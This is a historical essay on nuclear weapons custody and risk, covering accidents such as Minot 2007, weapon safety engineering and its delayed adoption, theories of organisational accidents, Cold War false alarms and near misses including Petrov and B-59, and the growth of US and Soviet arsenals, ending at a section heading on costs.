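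In the best-known failure since then, in August 2007, airmen at Minot, North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for 36 hours, according to Inkstick's *Human Fallibility*. There was no fire or crash, and because the missiles had modern safety devices, the mistake never came close to causing an explosion. But the Air Force had failed at the most basic part of custody, which is guarding weapons and knowing where they are. The mistake led to a shake-up of the service's leadership, and Chatham House describes new rules, such as putting placards on nuclear weapons in storage.

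### How engineers made the weapons safer

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work every time a leader orders their use and never at any other time. These aims conflict, because anything that blocks an accidental explosion may also block an intended one. In *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a training document for military medical staff, Reese explains several ways engineers dealt with this conflict.

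To cause a nuclear explosion, the explosives around a weapon's core have to go off at many points at once and squeeze the core evenly. A fire or a crash is more likely to set them off at a single point. In a "one-point safe" design, an explosion that starts at one point blows the bomb apart with no nuclear yield. Some early American designs did not meet this standard. Later weapons also use "insensitive" explosives, which a fire or an impact is very unlikely to set off, so an accident is less likely to scatter plutonium.

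To keep stray electricity from setting off the bomb, designers seal the parts that fire it behind a "strong link", a switch that stays open until it receives a signal too unusual for a short circuit or a lightning strike to produce. They put a "weak link" beside it, a part that the bomb needs in order to fire and that fails early under heat or shock. In a fire, the weak link should fail before the strong link does, leaving the weapon unable to go off. This design addresses the problem at Goldsboro, where the safeguards worked only if a crash did not resemble a normal drop.

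Coded locks, or permissive action links, protect against unauthorized use more than accidents. They keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code that higher commanders hold. Sandia recommended coded controls in 1961, along with a rule that nobody should be alone with a weapon, partly because allied squadrons in Europe were about to train with American bombs. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in 1962, but the Navy kept them off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War. Britain's last air-dropped bombs, which it retired in 1998, didn't have them either. The BBC reported in 2007 that crews armed those bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's.

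### Why the fixes took so long

Sandia's engineers had worked out strong links, weak links and unique signals by about 1972, but the United States kept some older weapons that lacked these safety features on alert until 1990.

Much of what is known about the delay comes from *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an insider's history by someone who spent some 30 years on weapon safety and control. The National Security Archive (2022) summarises it. When Sandia's engineers offered the Air Force devices to guard against handling mistakes, they tactlessly called them "goofproofers", and officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

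In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter recommending that the government modify or retire seven types of weapon carried by aircraft. Stevens records that the Pentagon and the AEC responded with "mostly delaying actions". His colleagues began showing officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. Some officials were furious because they saw it as an attack on how they managed the stockpile. A safety review in the mid-1970s could not determine how unsafe some weapons were. Senior officials decided that since no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, they could study the matter further and wait for better weapons to replace the old ones.

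In 1979 the Defense Department accepted in principle the case for changes, but one weapon of concern, a short-range missile called SRAM, stayed on bombers on alert. Peurifoy kept pressing, and according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), getting the last weapons he considered unsafe off alert took twelve years, briefings to more than 5,000 people, two high-level reviews and a journalist's exposé. He briefed Senator John Glenn in 1989, and the *Washington Post* published the story in 1990. By the end of that year, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned the missile from bombers on alert in peacetime.

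In December 1990 three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, reported to Congress on the whole arsenal. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), expressed concern that officials had known about serious problems for at least ten years and had not dealt with them. The physicists attributed this to Cold War priorities. Official policy required as much safety as was "consistent with operational requirements", and in practice the money went to new weapons first. The physicists saw no technical reason to delay putting modern electrical safety into every weapon. They also questioned the W88, a new submarine warhead that lacked insensitive explosives and sat close to rocket fuel that could detonate.

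Critics of state control can find considerable support in this history. The government knew about the dangers and had the remedies, but put off using them until a senator and a newspaper intervened. Secrecy made the delay easier, since voters could not object to a risk that officials had classified.

Defenders can answer that the safeguards worked. Bombs burned, fell from planes and hit the ground at high speed, and none produced a nuclear explosion. The Drell panel praised that record and the armed forces' "extreme care". The engineers who found the faults also worked within the government's programme, as employees of a laboratory that AT&T ran under contract, and some of them won. In the 1960s an AEC official named Richard Shay insisted that the Navy do more to stop a knowledgeable crew member from launching a Polaris missile without orders. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on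 changes, and Shay got a pay rise. By the mid-1990s even the disarmament campaigners at the Los Alamos Study Group were hosting an assessment, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, which found the arsenal fully protected against accidental nuclear explosions. (The United States still deploys the W88 without insensitive explosives.)

Both accounts are accurate. Luck played some part in avoiding an explosion, however much the accident-free years prove. The delay is a better guide to stewardship because it reflects how people acted. By that measure, I think the United States was good at engineering but poor at acting on what its engineers found. Some of Sandia's own managers share the blame with soldiers, since they resisted the changes for fear of implying that their earlier work had been imperfect.

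### Are such accidents inevitable?

Social scientists have two rival theories about organisations that run dangerous technology. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic one in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor. He argued that a system will sooner or later have a serious accident, however good its staff, if it is both complex and tightly coupled. "Complex" means that its parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and "tightly coupled" means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. He also argued that adding safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

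Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which all seemed to do much better than this. Their work became known as high-reliability theory. It attributes safety to leaders who put it first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, freedom for staff on the spot to act, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

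In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear forces to compare the theories. He thought this was a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military had money, discipline and an apparently excellent safety record. The files should show few close calls and prompt learning after each one if the optimists were right, but many close calls, some caused by the safeguards themselves, if Perrow was.

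At Thule, one of Sagan's best cases, a precaution against false alarms had created a new way to cause one. The B-52 was there because the Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling above the base's missile-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or the equipment had failed. But a bomber that crashed onto the base could have cut off the radar and the crew's reports at the same time, and if a bomb had exploded, commanders might have mistaken the explosion for the start of a war.

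Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He also gave more weight to politics inside organisations, where people hide errors to avoid blame and offices pursue different goals. The reaction to Sandia's burned parts closely matches that description.

La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man. His group, he said, had described how some unusual organisations worked and had never promised that good management could prevent every accident. Near misses are also hard to use as evidence for one theory over the other. At Goldsboro a single event, the bomber's break-up, defeated several safeguards, as Perrow would expect, but a backup held, as the Berkeley group would hope. Sagan's evidence about learning is more useful for judging them, because slow and defensive learning is a failure under either theory.

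### Soviet accidents

Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has ever published a list like the American one. The best-documented Soviet accidents are submarine losses at sea, where Western navies could find out about them. K-129 sank in the Pacific in 1968 with three nuclear missiles, and the CIA secretly raised part of it six years later. K-219 sank in the Atlantic in 1986 after an explosion in a missile tube, and the *Komsomolets* sank off Norway in 1989 with two nuclear torpedoes. None of these accidents caused a nuclear explosion. Very little is known about accidents at Soviet air bases, missile silos and storage sites.

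Chatham House points out that nuclear governments hide or play down accidents to avoid revealing weaknesses in their forces, and that this also keeps their organisations from learning from them. Researchers obtained much of the American record through freedom of information requests, often decades later, but Soviet citizens had no such law. The public record is also lacking for China, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The United States may therefore look like the most accident-prone custodian partly because it has released the most information.

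Schlosser would bet that the Soviet Union had a number of nuclear weapons accidents, because it had so many industrial accidents. That is a reasonable guess, but as far as is known, Soviet bombers did not fly around the clock with hydrogen bombs on board, as American bombers did. The Soviet Union may therefore have avoided accidents like those at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule, which all happened on such flights.

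## How close did false alarms and crises come to nuclear war?

The Strategic Air Command kept armed bombers in the air because it expected very little warning of a Soviet attack. The short warning time also affected how the United States planned to detect an attack and order a response. A false alarm could do far more harm than an accidentally dropped bomb, because a government that wrongly believed it was under attack might deliberately start a nuclear war.

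### From a sensor to a launch order

A missile fired from a silo in the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe the steps that would have filled that half-hour:

1. Satellites detected the heat of the missiles' engines shortly after launch.
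2. Some minutes later, ground radars picked up the missiles themselves. The designers wanted two kinds of sensor that relied on different physics, so that each could check the other.
3. Staff at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to the Strategic Air Command and two national command posts, one of them in the Pentagon.
4. If anything looked odd, duty officers at the four posts conferred by telephone. If a threat seemed possible, they called a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
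5. If the threat persisted, they called a "missile attack conference", which brought in the President.

In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four threat assessment conferences took place between the start of 1979 and the autumn of 1980, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

The President would have had three to seven minutes to decide, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Missiles from a submarine near the coast would have left even less time. The short deadline was partly a result of policy. Submarines at sea could survive an attack and retaliate later, but land-based missiles might be destroyed, so a President who wanted to be sure of using them had to order their launch before the first warheads landed. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that planners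 weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation when they adopted this "launch under attack" option in the late 1970s.

The US President can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons (2026) explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that an aide follows the President with a briefcase called the "football", and the President carries a card, the "biscuit", to prove who is giving the order. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the President's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with the present rule, according to polls. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to make the decision.

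For much of the Cold War, the President's sole authority over US nuclear weapons was incomplete. From the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised several senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him, and the next two presidents largely kept the arrangement. Some junior officers also had the physical means to fire without anyone's permission. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams et al., 2014), a Chatham House study, describes an example from 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. An American spy plane strayed over the Soviet far east, Soviet fighters chased it, and the Air Force sent two F-102 fighters from Alaska to escort it home. The F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and each pilot could have fired one alone by pressing a few buttons.

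Leaders delegated authority because an enemy who destroyed the capital could otherwise prevent any retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s for the same reason. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had fallen silent, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile force. Such delegation makes a surprise attack less tempting, but it also means more people could start a war by mistake.

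### A submarine near Cuba

On the same day as the spy plane's flight, American ships enforcing the blockade of Cuba found the Soviet submarine B-59. They dropped practice depth charges, small explosives, to signal it to surface. Washington had told Moscow it would use this signal, but nobody had told the submarines.

The submarine B-59 was carrying three nuclear torpedoes, according to Lewis and colleagues, though most accounts say one. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought that war might already have started. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, remembered him saying that they would attack and die but "sink them all". Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, persuaded Savitsky to wait for instructions, perhaps with help from the Communist Party's political officer, and the submarine then surfaced.

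All this rests on what a few men remembered decades later, and their accounts conflict. In 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came just after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing, and Savitsky briefly thought he was under attack. The orders are also uncertain. Another captain recalled that they could use a nuclear torpedo if depth charges holed the hull, if they came under fire on the surface, or if Moscow told them to. By those rules, Savitsky had no permission to fire one while B-59 was submerged with its hull intact.

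Arkhipov, now famous for refusing to agree to a launch, was probably using a veto that the rules gave him. On the other three submarines in the group, a launch needed the agreement of only the captain and the political officer. On B-59 it needed three officers, apparently because Arkhipov, the group's chief of staff, happened to be aboard. Procedure could also bring a crew closer to launching. On a sister submarine, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to ready the torpedoes mainly because he feared that the political officer would report him for seeming reluctant.

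### Test data and a faulty chip

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A West Coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land in the sea off Oregon. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call with Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The Pentagon staff had considered this but held off.

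Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not aboard.

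The satellites and radars showed no missiles, so commanders cancelled the alert (PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that people were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. But Senator Charles Percy, who was at NORAD then, remembered about six minutes of panic that felt like hours. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials drafted a reply saying the incident had demonstrated how reliably their safeguards worked, according to a National Security Archive document.

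The false alarm of 3 June 1980 is the best documented of all these cases. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from declassified files:

- **About 2.25 a.m.:** The Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine missiles, then 200 of them eighteen seconds later. NORAD said it saw none.
- **2.27:** The command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. The screens soon cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.
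- **2.31 to 2.39:** The screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens then showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.
- **2.49:** The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, although every command post had concluded that the data were false. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.
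- **2.57:** The conference ended.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent the other posts test messages showing zero incoming missiles, and the chip was randomly changing some of the zeros to twos. Three days after the first false alarm, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. The Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines, even though everyone now knew the system was producing errors.

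The best-known story about these alarms is hard to date. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributed the alarm to the exercise tape, which would put the story in November 1979, but the hour and the numbers fit June 1980 better. His account of these private calls is also second-hand.

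Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a war in June 1980. In their view "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly judged the machine's output to be false. Podvig, however, sees no good reason for calling the threat assessment conference when everyone already disbelieved the screens, and thinks the officers were following their checklists despite what the sensors showed. Both views are reasonable, because the checks prevented an irreversible step, but it took half an hour to end an alarm that officers had recognized as false within minutes.

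### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system's computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, stress how tense the period was, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe. Three weeks before the alarm, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

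Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the operators could not see any exhaust trails. He later said he also had "a funny feeling" in his gut. He had no proof, and had to wait another 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. Sunlight reflecting towards the satellite had probably caused the alarm.

Most of the detail comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. Nobody has found a good reason to doubt him, and a semi-official Russian history also mentions the alarm. The claim that he prevented a nuclear war is much weaker. He could not launch anything, and there were at least three higher command centres between him and anyone who could. The computers also sent the alarm up the chain automatically, so he could not have hidden it. The Soviet Union did not plan to fire in response to a satellite warning.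 An alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command to ready its forces, which would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing.

Petrov still did something difficult and useful. The satellites' designers were proud that computers instead of people assessed the warnings, and he contradicted the computers. If he had confirmed the alarm, frightened and ageing leaders would have depended on someone above him to notice the mistake.

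### Able Archer

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In its scenario, a war begins in Yemen and spreads until Moscow has taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway (Miles 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). In the usual telling, Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first.

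Soviet intelligence officers had been looking for signs of a surprise attack for several years, in an operation called RYaN. The Soviet bloc did react to the Able Archer exercise, with military moves that an American intelligence review quoted by the National Security Archive called "unparalleled in scale". The review described more than 36 intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and a week in which other military flights stopped, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, had worried about how Moscow would see the exercise, and the organisers dropped a plan for Reagan to take part.

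In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) rejects the story of a near-war. He uses archives from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that RYaN was nowhere near operational in 1983 and that Pact observers watched Able Archer calmly. Some Soviet officers support him. General Andrian Danilevich, who worked at the General Staff, said there was never a war scare there. General Ivan Yesin said his colleagues knew Able Archer was an exercise but could not completely rule out an attack. Torigian (2021) begins *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's article, with other famous Cold War stories that are probably untrue, such as Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations.

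Miles's evidence seriously weakens the popular version. The unusual military activity shows that some Soviet commanders took precautions, as cautious officers might during any large enemy exercise in a tense year, but not that the leadership considered attacking. Records of what the Politburo and the General Staff thought remain closed, so Miles cannot completely settle the question. No one is known to have stopped a war in November 1983, and war may not have been imminent.

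### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists in Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a missile from an American submarine. In December Norway had told Russia and other neighbours about the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated for what may have been the first time. He spoke by telephone with the chief of the General Staff for several minutes while they followed the rocket's path, until it was clear that it would not land in Russia. A former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) casts doubt on that, since several sources agree that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. According to EUCOM,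 the American military command for Europe, reports differ greatly on whether Yeltsin came close to ordering an attack, but the general view is that he saw no basis for one.

Those who doubt that the incident came close to nuclear war have the better case. A single rocket heading away from Russia, at a time of fairly good relations, gave Russia little reason to start one. The sensors worked, and so did the procedure for consulting the President. The failure was clerical, since someone had not passed on a letter, but it still led a head of state to discuss a possible nuclear attack.

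### Chatham House's thirteen cases

Lewis and colleagues studied thirteen incidents between 1962 and 2002, using declassified documents, testimony and interviews. They chose cases in which they believed someone had nearly used nuclear weapons through error or misperception, and left out weapons accidents. Their list includes every case above except the false alarm of October 1979, and also covers states that the false-alarm literature tends to neglect. In 1973, by one aide's account, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, refused her defence minister's request to prepare a nuclear demonstration during the war with Egypt and Syria. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, said that during fighting with India at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, he learned from President Clinton that his own army had moved nuclear warheads. But the army's commander, Pervez Musharraf, said that Sharif had known all about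 the operation in Kargil.

The study found that most of the incidents happened when political tension was already high, and that leaders and officers often lacked information that someone on their own side had. It concluded that accidental or mistaken use had been more likely than people thought, and that individuals had several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol. It recommended giving leaders more time to decide, involving more people in decisions, and avoiding large military exercises during crises.

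These are sensible recommendations, but the study is better at showing how things go wrong than how close they came to war. It defines risk as probability combined with consequences, so the risk from nuclear weapons is high at almost any probability. The authors admit that nobody can calculate exactly how close the world came, and it remains unclear how to turn near misses into odds. They also warn that their list may be incomplete. Their phrase about disobeying protocol does not accurately describe some of the cases, including Arkhipov's.

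### Did the system work, or did someone override it?

There are two common explanations for why these incidents did not end in war. Either layered checks worked as designed, with one part of the system catching another part's mistake, or somebody departed from procedure at the right moment. If the checks worked, the government deserves credit for building them, because they would probably work again with different people on duty. If an officer prevented a war by ignoring the rules, the credit belongs to that officer, because the government's rules had made war more likely and it was lucky that this officer was on duty.

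One way to tell these apart is to ask what would have happened if an average colleague had been in the same position and followed the rules. In November 1979 and June 1980 the result would probably have been the same, because the rules required officers to check the screens against the sensors. The Norwegian rocket incident also counts in the institution's favor, since Russian officers tracked the rocket and consulted the President as they were supposed to. The duty officer in October 1979 departed from procedure, but if he had followed it, Brzezinski would most likely have joined a call about one missile heading for the open sea.

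Petrov's case is more mixed than his reputation suggests. A more obedient officer might have confirmed the alarm, which counts against the people who designed his job. But the Soviet policy of waiting for explosions would probably still have prevented a launch, which counts in the state's favour. By Petrov's account, his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the logbook, which did little to encourage the next officer to use his judgement.

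B-59 is the strongest evidence that luck helped prevent nuclear war. The rule that three officers had to agree was a real check, but it applied to only one submarine in the group, and only because Arkhipov happened to be aboard. With a different third officer, or none, Savitsky might have fired. The Soviet government sensibly required a second opinion, but it had also sent nuclear torpedoes into a blockade without a reliable way to communicate with the men who controlled them.

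The American government also responded to its false alarms faster than it had to unsafe warheads. It took less than two months to approve a separate centre for testing NORAD's software, when such approvals normally took 12 to 18, and the centre opened in September 1980. NORAD changed the test message and installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

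But these checks had faced false alarms only in fairly calm times. Scott Sagan argued that officers might have gone further if an alarm had coincided with a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The checks also covered only American mistakes. In June 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces going on alert and reacted. An official would not rule out a chain reaction, and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

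## Why did governments build so many nuclear weapons?

The United States had about 24,000 nuclear warheads at the time of the false alarms of June 1980, about 7,000 fewer than at its peak. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) puts that peak at 31,255, in 1967. The country had about 300 warheads in 1950, and the number more than doubled between 1958 and 1960.

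The Soviet Union started later and went on building for longer. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, put the world peak at approximately 70,300 warheads in 1986. By then the American stockpile was down to about 23,300, so most of the world's warheads were Soviet. Their latest estimates, for the beginning of 2026, are:

| Country | Usable warheads | Total, including retired warheads |
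| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| **World** | **9,745** | **12,187** |

Most of these governments publish almost nothing about their arsenals, so the smaller figures are especially uncertain. But only the United States and the Soviet Union ever built tens of thousands of weapons. China faced both of them for decades with a couple of hundred. Any explanation for the huge arsenals therefore has to be specific to those two countries, and can't simply be that governments with nuclear weapons always build too many.

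### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union had a chance to avoid the arms race before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of atomic energy, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The authority would have its own inspectors, and no country could veto punishment for violations.

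The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether international control or disarmament should come first. According to the Atomic Archive, the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages, each after a stage of international control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb before serious negotiations began. The American plan required the Soviets to admit inspectors and give up their bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had accepted the Soviet plan, it would have given up its bombs with no way to check what happened in Soviet laboratories.

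In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. American stubbornness also made agreement harder. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that it had openly annoyed Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, none of them friendly to Moscow.

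A more flexible American offer might well have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. The U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control* describes both countries continuing their weapons work as the plan failed.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in August 1949. Two months later, the AEC asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, chaired the advisory committee.

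The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of developing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even. Designers could keep adding cheap fuel, so the bomb's explosive power would be limited only by what a plane or ship could carry. None of the eight members present would endorse a crash programme. Six wanted the United States to promise never to build the bomb, and warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the promise to depend on a similar one from the Soviet Union. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because the United States could probably detect a Soviet test and could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

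The AEC's five commissioners then split over the hydrogen bomb. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) told Truman that he and two other commissioners opposed developing it. He doubted that it would make the country stronger, and thought Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons as a cheap way to stay secure. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and build the bomb if that failed. Dean argued that renouncing it would give the Soviets a potential monopoly.

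Truman took the military's advice. When Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence came to see him on 31 January 1950, he had already made up his mind, and the meeting lasted seven minutes, according to Oxford University Press. Publicly, he said only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon three years later.

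Herbert York, a physicist who became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. His view is plausible as far as American security goes, because the United States had enough atomic bombs to deter an attack even if the Soviets had built the Super first. American restraint is much less likely to have stopped the Soviets, because they decided to build their own at about the same time as Truman or even earlier. Truman's worst mistake was probably to ignore Fermi and Rabi's proposal to ask for a pledge, since he would have risked little by asking and could still have gone ahead if the Soviets refused.

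In the same report, the committee also said it was not satisfied with the rate at which the country was making bomb material, suggested studying new plants, and urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. This makes the episode a poor example of scientists trying to stop the arms race. The AEC greatly expanded its plants in the early 1950s. Their output made the later stockpile possible, and most of the growth in numbers came from weapons the committee had no objection to.

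### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November a secret panel told President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. By 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles within about three years. Democrats called the expected American shortfall the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

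The missile gap was in America's favour. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that in 1961 the United States had about forty intercontinental missiles in service and the Soviets had four. Satellite photographs had shown how few the Soviets had. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was partly to blame for the American overestimates, since he had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But the estimates also tended to suit whoever made them. Air Force intelligence gave the highest figures, and the Air Force would get most of the new American missiles. The Army and Navy gave much lower figures.

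The build-up continued even after officials learned the truth. According to the journalist David Halberstam, Kennedy's staff thought that 450 land-based missiles would be enough, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, agreed. McNamara still asked for 950, because he thought it was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". The Air Force had wanted thousands, and the United States ended up with about a thousand.

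The missile gap explains less of the American arsenal than people might expect. By the end of 1960, the United States had more than 18,000 warheads but hardly any long-range missiles. Most of its weapons were aircraft bombs and short-range battlefield weapons, and it had ordered many of them before Sputnik.

### Armed services and their targets

Eisenhower wanted to hold down military spending, and he thought nuclear weapons were cheaper than a large army. This gave each armed service a reason to find a nuclear mission. The Air Force had its bombers, the Navy put bombs on carriers and then missiles on submarines, and the Army bought nuclear artillery shells, landmines and a launcher small enough for a jeep. In the late 1950s the Army estimated that it needed 151,000 nuclear weapons.

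Such figures came from a calculation that could justify almost any number. Planners listed targets, chose how certain they wanted to be of destroying each one, and worked out how many weapons that would take. In the late 1940s one war plan called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. Better intelligence revealed more airfields, factories and bases to add to the list. As the stockpile grew, planners could also include less important targets and aim several weapons at the important ones.

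By 1960 the US military services had separate war plans, and some targets appeared in more than one of them. Eisenhower ordered a single plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), hoping to end the duplication. A joint staff at Strategic Air Command headquarters started with a list of about 80,000 possible targets, chose some 3,700, and grouped those around 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. With enough warning, the United States would have fired more than 3,200 weapons at them.

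The planners counted damage from blast but not from fire or fallout, so their estimates understated the damage each weapon would do. In *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Fred Kaplan describes how one of Eisenhower's scientific staff tested the plan by looking up a Soviet city similar to Hiroshima. The plan assigned the city one 4.5-megaton bomb, followed by three 1.1-megaton bombs in case the first failed. Together, the four bombs had about 500 times the power of the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

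Eisenhower told an aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he approved it in December 1960. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not involved in the war. The planners said this would be difficult. Shoup replied that a plan to kill hundreds of millions of Chinese people in someone else's war was not a good plan.

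The following spring, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the White House an estimate of the deaths. By Ellsberg's account, they expected 325 million people to die in the Soviet Union and China within six months. They also expected about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, another 100 million among America's allies in Western Europe, mostly from fallout, and perhaps 100 million in nearby neutral countries. That comes to about 600 million, a fifth of everyone then alive. The breakdown depends on Ellsberg's memory, but a total in the hundreds of millions is easy to believe given the number and size of the bombs.

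The Soviet system had similar rivalries. In the late 1960s its missile designers fought so bitterly over the next generation of long-range missiles that people in the industry called the dispute the "little civil war". Leonid Brezhnev settled it in 1969, largely by letting the main rivals, Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, both build their missiles. Both men worked for the state, but they competed for its money much as private contractors would have.

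### What it cost

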